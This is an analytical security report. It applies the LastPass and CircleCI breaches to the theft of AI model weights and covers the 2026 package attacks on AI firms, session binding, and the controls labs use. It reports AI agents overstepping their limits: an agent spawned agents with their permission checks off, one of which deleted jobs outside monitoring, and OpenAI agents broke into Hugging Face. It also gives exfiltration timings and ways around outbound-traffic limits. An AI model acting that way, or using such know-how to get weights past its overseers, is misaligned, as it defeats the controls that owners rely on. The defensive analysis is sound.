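The next table rates nine controls for each compromised computer. "Stopped" means the intruder would have had to compromise another computer or person. "Slowed" means their existing access could still have been enough, but with more work or a greater risk of discovery. "Missed" means the control would have made little difference.

The ICO assessed managed devices and separate vaults for the home computer, and CircleCI commented on step-up authentication. The other verdicts are inferences from the published facts, and they assume that the company had set up the control properly and that the intruder had no other way in.

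| Control | LastPass developer's laptop | LastPass engineer's home computer | CircleCI engineer's laptop | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed device | Missed | Probably stopped | Missed | ICO for LastPass; inference for CircleCI |
| Separate personal and work vaults | Missed | Slowed | Missed | ICO for the home computer; otherwise inference |
| Hardware key at login | Missed | Missed | Missed | Inference |
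| Session tied to one device | Unclear | Slowed | Slowed | Inference |
| Step-up authentication | Missed | Slowed | Slowed | CircleCI's statement and inference |
| Short-lived keys | Missed | Slowed | Missed | Inference |
| Network restrictions | Missed | Probably stopped | Slowed | Inference |
| Keys split between people | Stopped theft of the backups | Stopped | Missed | ICO's facts for the developer's laptop; otherwise inference |
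| Alerts on bulk reads | Slowed | Slowed | Missed | Inference |

#### Controls on the computer and the login

The ICO found that LastPass should have opened the engineer's work vault only to company computers running approved software, which would not have included an old copy of Plex. The ICO conceded that this would have reduced the risk "significantly" without removing it, since an intruder got into the developer's laptop even though it belonged to the company. The CircleCI laptop was probably managed as well. CircleCI's antivirus software failed to detect the malware, and the company later used its device-management software to block it.

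A written rule against using home computers for work might not have been enough. The engineer's personal and work vaults shared a master password, so an engineer who obeyed the rule would still have typed it at home to open the personal vault. The keylogger would have recorded it, and the intruder could then have tried it on the work vault. It is unknown whether the trusted-device cookie would also have worked there if the engineer had never opened the work vault on that machine. LastPass needed to make the vault service reject computers that the company did not manage, or to give the two vaults different passwords.

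Separate vaults alone would only have delayed the intruder. The ICO accepted that the intruder could have waited until the engineer opened the work vault directly. Separate vaults would not have protected the developer's laptop, from which the intruder took source code, or CircleCI, where no vault was involved.

A hardware key protects the login, but the intruders used access granted after it. The LastPass developer and the CircleCI engineer had both already completed MFA. On the home computer, the trusted-device cookie let the intruder skip the second login check, so requiring a hardware key instead of a code would have made no difference. The hardware keys that LastPass has since issued would block this route only if the company also stopped letting trusted devices skip that check. The ICO does not record whether it has.

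#### Controls on the session

Tying a session to one device fits the CircleCI theft best, because the intruder copied the cookie and used it from somewhere else. A bound cookie would soon have stopped working there. Delitz gives a typical lifetime of five to ten minutes, but that may be long enough to generate a production access token. The token would have kept working after the cookie expired, unless CircleCI had also bound the token to the laptop. The intruder could also have worked through the infected laptop, where the session would have stayed valid.

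The same method could have protected the LastPass engineer's trusted-device cookie. The intruder would then have had to log in to the vault from the engineer's desktop, which the intruder already controlled remotely. That would have been slower and easier for the engineer to notice.

LastPass never discovered how the intruder took over the login, so it is unclear what would have stopped them at the developer's laptop. Investigators traced the August alert to an internet address associated with the laptop. If the intruder was working through the laptop, binding the login session to it would not have helped.

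Step-up authentication would have helped at CircleCI if the company had required fresh proof of identity each time an engineer generated a production token. Malware on an engineer's laptop can capture a typed code, so a hardware key that the engineer must physically touch would have been stronger proof. Even then, an intruder on the laptop could have waited until the engineer generated a token for real work and copied it. CircleCI said only that its new checks would "help" prevent such access.

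At LastPass, the service would have had to demand a fresh proof of identity before it sent the encrypted vault to the user's computer. The vault opens on that computer, so malware there can read whatever the engineer reads. The check would have blocked the intruder's logins from elsewhere, but not theft through the engineer's home computer while the vault was open. It would have done little against the intrusion through the developer's laptop, because programmers copy code too often for a company to demand a new proof every time.

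#### Controls on the keys and the data

LastPass replaced its AWS access keys in August 2022, and the intruder opened the vault that contained the replacement a day later. Access keys that lasted only hours would have been harder to exploit. The copying went on for five weeks, so the intruder would have had to fetch a new key many times, and LastPass would have had a chance to catch them each time. But a few hours might have been enough to copy one complete backup.

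The SSE-C key could not be short-lived in the same way, because it has to decrypt a backup for as long as the company keeps the backup. Short-lived keys would not have protected the source code on the developer's laptop either, although they would have made any credentials in the code less useful.

At CircleCI the intruder could generate tokens, so even if each token had expired quickly, they could have kept generating new ones while the session lasted. Temporary permissions would have worked better, because on most days an engineer who had to request production access for each job would have had none for the intruder to use.

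Network restrictions would probably have stopped the theft of the LastPass backups. Amazon's storage can refuse requests from outside a company's network, even when they carry a valid key. The intruder would have needed a company laptop to enter LastPass's network, and the engineer's home desktop was not one. Companies need their backups most in a disaster, when their own network may be down, so a company that uses this control also needs a separately protected emergency route.

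CircleCI's intruder connected through hosting companies and a commercial VPN. If CircleCI had accepted production logins only from its own network, it would have refused these connections, and the intruder would have had to route them through the infected laptop. The LastPass intruder had already done the equivalent on the developer's laptop by following the developer into the company's VPN.

CircleCI recommends a similar restriction to its customers. It publishes the IP addresses its machines can connect from, so that customers can refuse connections from anywhere else. A secret stolen from a customer who had done this would not have worked directly from the thief's own computer.

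Splitting keys between people is the only control in the table that would have stopped an intruder on either LastPass computer from stealing the backups. LastPass had only partly separated the keys, since one engineer's vault contained everything the stolen code lacked. Four engineers each had the whole decryption key, so the intruder had four places to find it.

Suppose an intruder has a 5% chance of opening any one engineer's vault. With a complete key in each of four vaults, the intruder's chance of getting the key is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. If LastPass had divided the key so that any two of the four engineers had to combine their parts, the intruder would have needed to open at least two vaults, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95⁴ − 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³, or about 1.4%. The real gain would be smaller, because one engineer's vault may contain information that helps the intruder open the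 next. The drawback is that the company would always need two engineers to restore a backup, including at night and on holidays.

Splitting CircleCI's encryption keys would not have helped, because the program that decrypted customers' secrets had to assemble the whole key in memory. Requiring a second engineer to approve each production login would have stopped the intruder earlier, unless that engineer approved the request without checking it.

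Alerts on bulk reads work only after the reading has begun. They might have limited how many of the 14 repositories the intruder took from the developer's account. An alert on the first backup download could have stopped the copying, which went on for five weeks, although the intruder would already have had the first file. Because the intruder imitated the engineer's normal activity, a simple rule that someone must confirm every full copy of a customer backup could have worked better than a general search for odd behaviour. Such copies should rarely leave storage, so a company can check each one.

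The alert also has to reach somebody who will act on it. The October alerts took up to 18 days to reach LastPass's security team. CircleCI reported a single day of copying, so an alert would probably have come too late to stop the theft, but it could have led the company to warn customers sooner.

### How far device-bound sessions had spread by late 2026

CircleCI could not have used Chrome's device-bound sessions in 2022, but it could have used an existing control to check that each login came from an enrolled computer. Device-bound sessions have since moved from trials into ordinary use, though coverage is still patchy. They guard against the theft of session cookies, and Okta, which sells login services to businesses, cites an estimate by the security company SpyCloud that about 17.3 billion were stolen from infected devices in 2024.

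W3C, the web standards body, published the first public draft of *Device Bound Session Credentials* in August 2025. An earlier attempt, Token Binding, tied cookies to the encrypted connection between browser and website. According to Delitz, it failed because large sites often end that connection at an intermediate server, and passing information about it on to the application proved too difficult. The new system uses ordinary web requests, which pass through such servers without trouble.

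Google has turned the protection on for both personal and business accounts in Chrome on Windows, and administrators cannot switch it off. Ackerman and colleagues report that theft of protected sessions fell significantly, but give no figure. Microsoft (2026) listed the feature in version 147 of its Edge browser, released on 9 April.

Macs have lagged behind, which matters because the LastPass developer's laptop was a Mac and the CircleCI laptop probably was too. Helme, a security researcher, explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* that Google is releasing the feature there in stages from Chrome 147. It is off by default in the browser's code for Macs, and Google switches it on remotely for some users. Helme found that Google had put his Mac in a comparison group without the protection. Forcing the main setting on did not help, because Google had also disabled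 the part of Chrome that creates the key.

Delitz checked the other browsers on 3 October 2026. Apple had announced no plans for Safari, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had taken a negative position on the standard. Chrome did not offer the protection on Linux, Android or iPhones.

Websites also have to add support themselves. *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (Helme, 2026) describes how a security monitoring service did so in just under four months. It tested the feature on its own staff from 7 May, offered it to 1% of logins in late July and reached 100% on 1 September. Three weeks later, 67.7% of active sessions had a bound key. Helme believes the service was among the first outside Google to do this, and warns that its users, mostly security professionals and developers, do not have typical browsers.

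The remaining third of sessions used ordinary cookies, because the site falls back to them when a browser does not support the feature. The fallback keeps people from losing access, but a thief can still reuse those cookies on another computer. An employer that wants full coverage would have to require a supported browser and computer, which is practical only for machines it manages.

The CircleCI intruder stole an SSO session, so session protection matters at least as much at login providers as at individual websites. Okta took part in Google's trials, but in April 2026 Google was still working on extending the protection across SSO logins. *Device-Bound Single Sign-On* describes Okta's own version, which was in early access. Every browser and many applications on a computer share one session tied to that computer's hardware. It works only on computers that the employer has registered with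 Okta, so it could protect a company laptop like CircleCI's but not an unregistered home computer like the LastPass engineer's.

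## What a stolen login on an AI researcher's laptop could reach

The kinds of login that the LastPass and CircleCI intruders stole can give access to model weights when they are taken from an AI researcher's laptop. Anyone who has the weights, suitable software and enough computing power can run the model without going through its developer.

### What a research laptop holds

Researchers write code on a laptop but usually train large models on a cluster, a group of powerful machines with shared storage. They typically connect to it with SSH, a program for logging in to another computer. SSH can identify a user by a private key kept in a file on the laptop. If a passphrase protects that file, the researcher typically types it once, and a helper program then holds the unlocked key in memory.

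Once logged in, the researcher asks a scheduler to run a job on a number of chips. The job reads training data from the shared storage and regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so a crash does not waste weeks of work.

The laptop usually also holds a token for a model repository such as Hugging Face, where people store and share trained models, some of them private. Another key gives access to an experiment tracker, which records the settings and results of each training run. The tracker often lists where each checkpoint is stored, so a thief would not have to search for it. The LastPass intruder had a similar advantage after copying the company's internal documents.

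| On the laptop | What it opens | How long a stolen copy usually works |
|---|---|---|
| SSO session in the browser | Internal applications and the cloud console | Hours or days |
| SSH private key | The cluster and code stores | Until someone removes the matching public key |
| Cloud access key | Storage and rented machines | Hours if it is temporary, otherwise until someone replaces it |
| Model repository token | Private models and datasets | Until its expiry date, if it has one, or until someone cancels it |
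| Experiment tracker key | Settings, results and often the location of checkpoints | Until someone cancels it |
| Coding agent's settings and login | The agent's own service and any others connected to it | Depends on each service |

Malware already looks for many of these items. According to Security Boulevard's *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026), a program hidden in a code editor add-on searched for GitHub credentials, AWS access keys and tokens for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. It also searched for vaults from 1Password, a LastPass competitor, and for the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

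A coding agent is a program that uses an AI model to read files, edit code and run commands for its user. It runs under the researcher's account, so it can open the same files and use the same credentials as the researcher unless the researcher or employer restricts it. Its settings may also contain tokens for the services connected to it.

An intruder who can change those settings can use the agent to attack its user. Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* reports findings from Google's threat intelligence team on several intrusions at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. The attackers used AI to help deceive employees, then got into internal code repositories and altered the Claude Code configuration files so that the agent downloaded a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continuing access. Colleagues who work on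 the same code may share those files, so one stolen login could infect several laptops. The victims were not AI developers, but research teams share code and agent settings in the same way.

Academic researchers often connect to a cluster from a laptop they own, so their cluster login is on the same machine as their personal software. The LastPass engineer likewise used a work vault on a computer that had an old copy of Plex installed.

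### How the two breaches map onto a cluster

Many researchers read checkpoints as routinely as the CircleCI engineer generated production access tokens. They load one to resume a training run, measure the model's performance, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. The storage service will accept the same request from an intruder who has the researcher's login.

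The intruder might have less to do than at CircleCI, where the thief also had to extract the encryption keys. Cloud storage services commonly encrypt stored files but decrypt them automatically for anyone with permission to read them, so a thief using a researcher's account gets a readable copy of any checkpoint the researcher can open.

A research team may also share one storage key for starting jobs, kept in a shared folder of the team's password manager. Four people at LastPass held the keys to its backups, but a research team might have 30 keyholders. If an intruder has an independent 5% chance of opening each person's vault, the chance of getting the key rises from about 18.5% with four vaults to 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, with 30. A shared key also makes the theft harder to investigate, because the storage logs show which key was used but not who used it.

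A model's weights must be loaded in readable form on the chips that run it, so encrypting the stored files does not protect the weights while the model is running. They are then exposed in memory, like the encryption keys that CircleCI's intruder took. A job that a researcher starts normally runs under the researcher's own account, and an intruder with that account may not need further privileges to read the job's memory. The machines that serve a company's customers usually run under separate accounts, which a researcher's login should not give access to.

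But an encryption key is typically 32 bytes long, and a terabyte of weights is about 30 billion times larger. A large model's weights are also spread over the memory of many chips, often in several machines, so copying a checkpoint from storage would usually be much easier than collecting the pieces from memory.

### Where the comparison fails

Both companies lost records that were useful in small pieces. A single customer's AWS key is worth stealing on its own. LastPass's database was split into shards, but one shard could still contain everything needed to attack some customers' vaults. By contrast, each of a large model's files holds only part of its weights. A thief with 19 of 20 files has a model that does not work, and would need skill, data and computing power to replace the missing part.

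To use stolen weights, the thief also needs to know how the parts of the model fit together. Free software can handle this for a published type of model. For a company's own design, the thief may need the company's source code, including the code that reassembles a checkpoint saved by hundreds of chips.

The largest difference may be who can read the files. Some companies keep the weights of their most capable models behind separate access controls and let researchers use these models only through an internal service. An intruder with a stolen login could then query the model until the login stops working, but could not copy the weights. Companies seldom publish how many employees can read the weights, so outsiders cannot tell how far this protection extends.

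Restricting access to a model can be less effective if copies of it are stored elsewhere. A team may fine-tune the model and save the result in ordinary shared storage, where more people can read it. The fine-tuned version has most of the original's abilities and is worth nearly as much to a thief. LastPass's cloud backups raised the same problem because they contained copies of customer data.

### How long the copying would take

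A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers it learns in training, multiplied by the storage each one takes. Some freely downloadable models have reached a trillion parameters, which take one terabyte at one byte each and two terabytes at two bytes each. A checkpoint saved during training can be several times larger because it may also contain running averages that the training program uses to resume. A trillion-parameter model's checkpoint is 12 terabytes if it stores three 4-byte numbers per parameter.

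Copying one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, a common speed for home broadband, and about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second. Real transfers usually take longer because connections seldom run at full speed throughout.

| What the thief copies | Size | 100 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 140 gigabytes | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 2 minutes |
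| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| Training checkpoint, 1 trillion parameters, 12 bytes each | 12 terabytes | 11 days | 27 hours | 2.7 hours |

The two intruders had far longer. By the ICO's dates, the copying of LastPass's backups went on for 34 days, in which a connection of 100 megabits per second can carry about 37 terabytes. CircleCI shut off the engineer's access 13 days after the theft. At the same speed, that is enough time to copy 14 terabytes, which is more than the training checkpoint in the table.

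CircleCI logged copying on only one day, and the engineer's account stayed open for 13 days afterwards. In 24 hours, a thief could copy 1.1 terabytes at 100 megabits per second, or 11 terabytes at 1 gigabit per second.

How fast a thief can copy the files depends on the route. If the storage accepts a valid key from anywhere, as LastPass's did, the thief can copy them straight to a rented server, and the speed of the researcher's connection does not matter. If the storage accepts requests only from the company's network, the files may have to pass through the infected laptop, which must then upload everything it downloads. Home connections often upload more slowly than they download. At 20 megabits per second, uploading one terabyte takes 4.6 days, and the copying stops whenever the researcher closes the laptop. The researcher might also notice the slow connection.

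A slower copy is harder to detect by volume. Copying one terabyte over 13 days takes an average of 7.1 megabits per second, roughly the rate of a high-definition video stream, and copying it over 34 days takes 2.7 megabits per second. Large reads are also normal inside a cluster, since a job may load a whole checkpoint every time it starts. A theft differs from these reads because it sends the data out of the cluster to an unfamiliar destination.

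The size of the weights therefore gives a company hours or days to stop a theft, if somebody notices it. Neither LastPass nor CircleCI noticed the theft of its data while the copying was going on.

### One poisoned package, several AI companies

Intruders have kept getting into companies through developers' computers, as in the Bybit theft of February 2025. In May 2026, a single campaign affected developers at several companies, including two large AI companies.

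The attack started with TanStack, a collection of free software for building user interfaces. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*, a group called TeamPCP exploited weaknesses in how TanStack publishes its packages and released 84 malicious files across 42 packages on 11 May. More than 170 packages from various publishers were compromised that day.

Developers install such packages with a single command, which may fetch dozens of others they did not choose. The code runs with the developer's permissions. The malware, called Shai-Hulud, was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It stole credentials from the developer's machine and could use them to publish poisoned versions of other packages.

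OpenAI, the French AI company Mistral, and GitHub described what happened to them in, respectively, *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), an advisory (2026), and *Investigation update* (2026).

| Company | Where the intrusion began | What the intruder reached | What the company said was unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two employees' devices | Some internal source code repositories, from which it took a limited number of credentials | User data, production systems and intellectual property, as far as it could find |
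| Mistral | A developer's device | A system for managing code, and Mistral's published packages | Hosted services, user data, and research and testing environments |
| GitHub | One employee's device | About 3,800 internal repositories | Customer information stored outside those repositories, as far as it could find |

#### OpenAI

The malware used the two employees' access to enter repositories they were allowed to read. These also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps so that computers can check that they come from the company. The code stolen from LastPass had contained certificates too. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused its certificates, but it replaced them, and users of its Mac apps had until 12 June to install new versions.

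OpenAI ended the affected users' sessions and replaced all the credentials in the affected repositories. LastPass had been more selective in August 2022.

After an earlier attack through a package called Axios, OpenAI had begun rolling out settings that would have blocked the download, including a minimum age for new packages. The two devices did not have them yet.

#### Mistral

The worm used its access to publish malicious versions of Mistral's packages, which other companies' developers use to connect their programs to Mistral's models. Each version stayed online for about three hours. The JavaScript versions did not work because they referred to a missing file. The Python version ran as soon as a program loaded the package, and it collected credentials from their usual storage locations.

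The Python version of the malware ran only on Linux, the operating system of most research clusters. A researcher who tested the code on a Mac would have been safe, but running the same code on a cluster could have exposed the credentials there. The malicious file was called "transformers", like a widely used library for running AI models, so it would not have looked out of place on a research machine.

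TeamPCP then offered to sell what it said were 450 of Mistral's repositories for $25,000, and threatened to publish everything if it found no buyer within a week, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. It said the five gigabytes of data included code for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models. Five gigabytes is too little for a large model's weights but enough for a lot of source code, and would take less than seven minutes to copy at 100 megabits per second.

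Mistral confirmed to reporters that the hackers had compromised a code management system, but said the affected data was not part of its core repositories. In its advisory, the company reported "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure", which can be true only if "global infrastructure" excludes the code management system. LastPass used a similarly narrow definition of "production" in its assurances.

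#### GitHub

GitHub detected its intrusion on 18 May, a week after the attack on TanStack. An employee had installed a poisoned extension for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. According to Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* (2026), reports identified it as a version of Nx Console. Security Boulevard traced the extension back to a TanStack package, which had infected the computer of a developer at Narwhal Technologies, the maker of Nx Console. The extension gave the intruders access to GitHub's source code.

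GitHub said that TeamPCP's figure of about 3,800 repositories was broadly consistent with its investigation. Some of the repositories contained extracts from customers' support conversations. GitHub replaced its most important secrets on the day it discovered the breach and the day after. On 26 May, it told customers who run GitHub on their own servers to install a new key for checking updates.

#### How far to trust the statements

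OpenAI published its statement two days after the attack on TanStack, and Mistral closed its investigation after three. Their conclusions depend on the evidence investigators had found by then. LastPass also reported no evidence of access to customer data in September 2022, while an intruder was copying its backups. Like LastPass, OpenAI had outside investigators, but neither OpenAI nor Mistral has published logs that would let others check its conclusions.

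Credentials stolen in May could also cause losses later. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reported in September that someone had used a GitHub token linked to the TanStack attack to copy about 170 private repositories from CrowdSec, a security company. The token belonged to a former employee's account, which still had access to the code after the employee left.

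### Packages aimed at AI developers

Two more attacks in October 2026 involved software that AI developers use directly. LiteLLM lets a program call many companies' AI models in the same way. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) reported that version 1.107.0 stole credentials whenever Python started and could download more code. Most machine-learning research uses Python, so the malware could run on an infected machine even when the researcher was doing unrelated work.

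An old LiteLLM master key had leaked and nobody had revoked it, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). Attackers used it to steal GitHub tokens, then took over the project's process for releasing new versions. This gave them a way onto the computers of everyone who installed the update.

The other package came from Tensorlake, a company that makes infrastructure for AI applications. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports that version 0.5.144 contained the same kind of worm, which could collect credentials and publish more poisoned packages.

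### Weights taken by another route

Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the second began at an outside cloud provider, which hosted the company's research machines, and not on an employee's laptop. Criminals attacked the provider on 23 October, and the next day they used it to get into the machines and run a program of their own.

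The intruder gained access to billing records, datasets and other AI-related data at Fireworks AI. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) lists model weights among the data affected. Fireworks notified its customers on 9 November, 16 days after the intruder reached the machines, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

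How much such a loss matters depends on the model. Notion, which makes software for organising work, used Fireworks partly to run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Losing a private version that a customer had fine-tuned on its own data would matter more.

The Fireworks case also shows that laptop controls cover only some of the routes to a research machine. The cloud provider had its own access, and an intruder who took over that access did not need a researcher's login.

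Some thieves want computing power more than models. Fireworks linked its breaches to a wave of attacks that Google calls "LLMJacking", in which criminals use stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense, often reselling the access. Greig reports that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations. A researcher's cloud login can give access to the same expensive chips. The company will eventually see those charges on a bill, but copying a checkpoint leaves the original in place and the model running normally, so the company has to find that theft in its logs.

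## Protecting laptops that have cluster and storage access

No research group can count on keeping malware off every laptop. CircleCI's antivirus software missed the program that stole its engineer's session, and the LastPass developer's laptop was compromised even though it had the company's standard security tools. A group has more control over what an infected laptop can access, because that depends mostly on how the group sets up its cluster and storage.

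### Logging in

LastPass required a company laptop to enter its internal network, but its vault service accepted logins from any browser, including the one on an engineer's home desktop. A research group should therefore block personal computers at the cluster and the storage themselves. To do this, the employer installs a cryptographic certificate on each laptop it manages, and the login service rejects logins from any computer without one.

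The AI company Anthropic reported in February 2026 that only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems containing model weights. These devices run only software the company has approved in advance, a control called binary allowlisting. Researchers have to carry a second computer for personal use and wait for approval of new tools. Allowlisting also protects researchers less than office staff, because Python is an approved program and runs whatever code a researcher downloads. In its May 2025 security report, Anthropic claimed only that allowlisting and its detection software block "less sophisticated malware".

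The next step is to remove stored keys. In the CrowdSec theft, the stolen GitHub token belonged to someone who had already left the company. An SSH key on a researcher's laptop can also keep working after the researcher leaves.

A group can replace such keys with certificates that expire within hours. Each morning the researcher logs in through SSO with a hardware key, and a server signs an SSH certificate that works for, say, ten hours. The cluster trusts the server's signature and needs no list of individual keys, so when someone leaves, closing their SSO account ends their access the same day. Cloud providers offer temporary storage credentials that work similarly. The daily login takes a minute, but finding and rewriting every old script that contains a permanent key takes much longer.

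An intruder who stays on the laptop can still use each day's new certificate. Anthropic requires a new login every hour for privileged cloud accounts. It also rejects sensitive operations from outside approved networks, so a thief cannot simply use a stolen token on their own server to perform them.

### Permissions inside the cluster

At the UK's Ministry of Justice, teams had shared accounts between areas of one platform, so a single credential could expose several teams' secrets. Research clusters are prone to the same problem because a disk that everyone can read is convenient for reusing colleagues' checkpoints. If each project has its own storage and member list, a stolen login exposes only that person's current projects. But somebody has to maintain the lists, and researchers have to ask before they can reuse work from other projects.

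Groups should also separate permission to read checkpoints from permission to submit jobs. The CircleCI intruder could reach customer data because one engineer's ordinary login could generate a production token. On a cluster, a training job has to read a checkpoint, but the researcher who starts it rarely needs a personal copy. The scheduler can give each job its own temporary identity, and the storage system can grant read access to that identity but not to the researcher's. An intruder with the researcher's login could then start jobs but not download the checkpoint directly.

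They could still submit a job that reads the checkpoint and sends it elsewhere. The separation works only if the cluster also blocks outbound traffic, or if jobs that touch the most sensitive weights run only reviewed code. Anthropic proposed research tools that give no direct access to weights in plans published in October 2024. Such a tool might run a test on the model and return the scores. People who study a model's internal workings need more than scores, so the group must let them run their own code on the machines that hold the weights, under closer supervision.

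The LastPass engineer's vault held both the storage access key and the key that decrypted the backup key. A group that encrypts its checkpoints can easily repeat this mistake by saving the storage password and the decryption key in the same shared folder. It is safer to keep the decryption key in a key service that only approved jobs can call, so that nobody has a copy.

Coding agents need limits too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, describes an incident that began when an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, and the company learned of them from the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant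 to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. If the agent had run under an identity that could delete only its own jobs, the mistake would have done little harm.

### After an intrusion

After an intruder stole its source code, LastPass replaced the plaintext secrets first and left the encrypted backup key in place. The intruder soon found the means to decrypt that key. A research group whose repository is stolen should list every secret in it, including the encrypted ones, and replace them all. If one of those secrets is a key that encrypts checkpoints, the group must also re-encrypt the checkpoints with the new key. Re-encrypting a 12-terabyte checkpoint over a fast internal network takes hours.

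LastPass's October alerts went to a mailing list whose members misunderstood who should investigate. A group should name one person on duty and a deputy, and let either of them cut off an account without asking permission.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its own AI models. The most serious alerts page its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The same rule would suit an unexplained bulk copy of model weights, although false alarms would sometimes stop legitimate experiments.

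### Controls specific to model weights

#### Limits on outbound data

Model weights are much larger than most of what a researcher sends out of a cluster, such as code, charts and test results. A limit on outbound traffic therefore hinders a thief more than a researcher. If the whole cluster is limited to 10 megabits per second, copying out a two-terabyte model takes 18.5 days. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about six months.

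Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* introduced these limits as a preliminary measure and explained that unusual traffic could also trigger a block. ASL-3 is the company's name for the protections on models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. By August 2026, Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

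A thief can shorten the delay. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of two bytes shrinks the two-terabyte model to 500 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. Using several stolen accounts gets around a per-person limit. The thief can also upload the weights to their own account on a site the cluster is allowed to reach, such as GitHub or Hugging Face, so the block has to cover uploads to approved sites.

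Researchers can no longer install a package or send a dataset to a collaborator without thinking about it. A local copy of the common package collections solves most of the problem with packages. It can also hold back new releases for a few days, which gives other people time to notice a malicious one. Other transfers need exceptions, and these accumulate. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses among the work it still had to do.

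#### Approval by two people

Anthropic's 2025 report describes two-party control over access to model weights. An employee who needs access touches a physical security key and writes a justification, a second person must approve the request, and the permission expires automatically. One stolen login is not enough to get the weights, whereas at LastPass a stolen login to any one of four vaults exposed the whole decryption key.

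Requiring a colleague to approve access to a model can delay a researcher's work at night, and even more over a holiday. Approvers who receive dozens of requests may stop reading them. An intruder on the researcher's laptop can also wait for a genuine approval and use the access while it lasts, so each approval should cover only one model for a few hours.

#### Remote workspaces

In a remote workspace, a machine beside the cluster stores the researcher's files and credentials and runs the editor and coding agent. The laptop receives a picture of the screen and sends back keystrokes. LastPass now allows a similar setup for employees permitted to work from a personal computer.

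Malware that searches the laptop for SSH keys and cloud credentials would find none, and the cluster would block outbound connections from a poisoned package installed in the workspace. But malware on the laptop can still record the screen, or type commands while the session is open. The group has to turn off file transfer, and preferably also copying and pasting to the laptop, because the weights could leave either way.

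The researcher notices a delay on a slow connection and cannot work on a plane. The group also pays for the machines. People who debug graphics-heavy programs or like to test small models on their own laptops are affected most.

### What AI developers say they do

The largest developers' published controls resemble these practices, but they describe them in very different detail.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
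|---|---|---|---|
| Second person's approval for weights | Required, and temporary | Listed among protections for unreleased weights | Possible measure at Security Level 3 |
| Outbound data | Limited in rate; clusters block it by default | Restricted by default where models run | Possible measure at Security Level 3 |
| Employees' devices | Only approved, company-managed devices | Device controls, without detail | Relies on Google's general security systems |
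| Length of privileged logins | One hour in the cloud | Not specified | Not specified |
| Outside checks it names | Certifications, audits and hired attackers | Certifications, audits and hired attackers | Penetration tests, without saying by whom |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU's code of practice for AI developers and a California law on frontier AI, also lists encryption, MFA and detailed logs. In August 2026 OpenAI strengthened isolation for research that runs untrusted code and reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges. It did this after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so the changes are meant to contain models as well as keep out thieves.

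Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) assigns a security level to each dangerous ability a model might have. Models that could greatly help with cyberattacks get "Security Level 2+", which is meant to stop insiders and well-funded criminals. Google recommends Level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and Level 4 for those that can fully replace its AI research teams. These levels are recommendations, and Google may accept weaker security if it matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

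Anthropic is the most specific about which attackers it cannot stop. Its ASL-3 protections do not cover nation states with new attack methods, or insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. According to rud.is, the August 2026 report adds that no leading AI developer can yet stop such attackers. Anthropic also attached caveats to six of its ten listed controls, but it redacted the caveats and did not identify the six controls. Withholding the caveats makes sense because they could guide an attacker, but readers cannot tell whether a rule such as two-person approval has exceptions.

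### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic and OpenAI both cite SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accountant tests whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 certifies that the company has a system for managing security risks. Neither shows that a thief could not copy a particular model. Anthropic also had outside experts audit the early design of its ASL-3 controls. It reports that they made important suggestions but has not said what those suggestions were.

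Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has been able to commission outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, disputes that the company meets its own standard for protecting model weights. There is not enough published evidence to settle the question.

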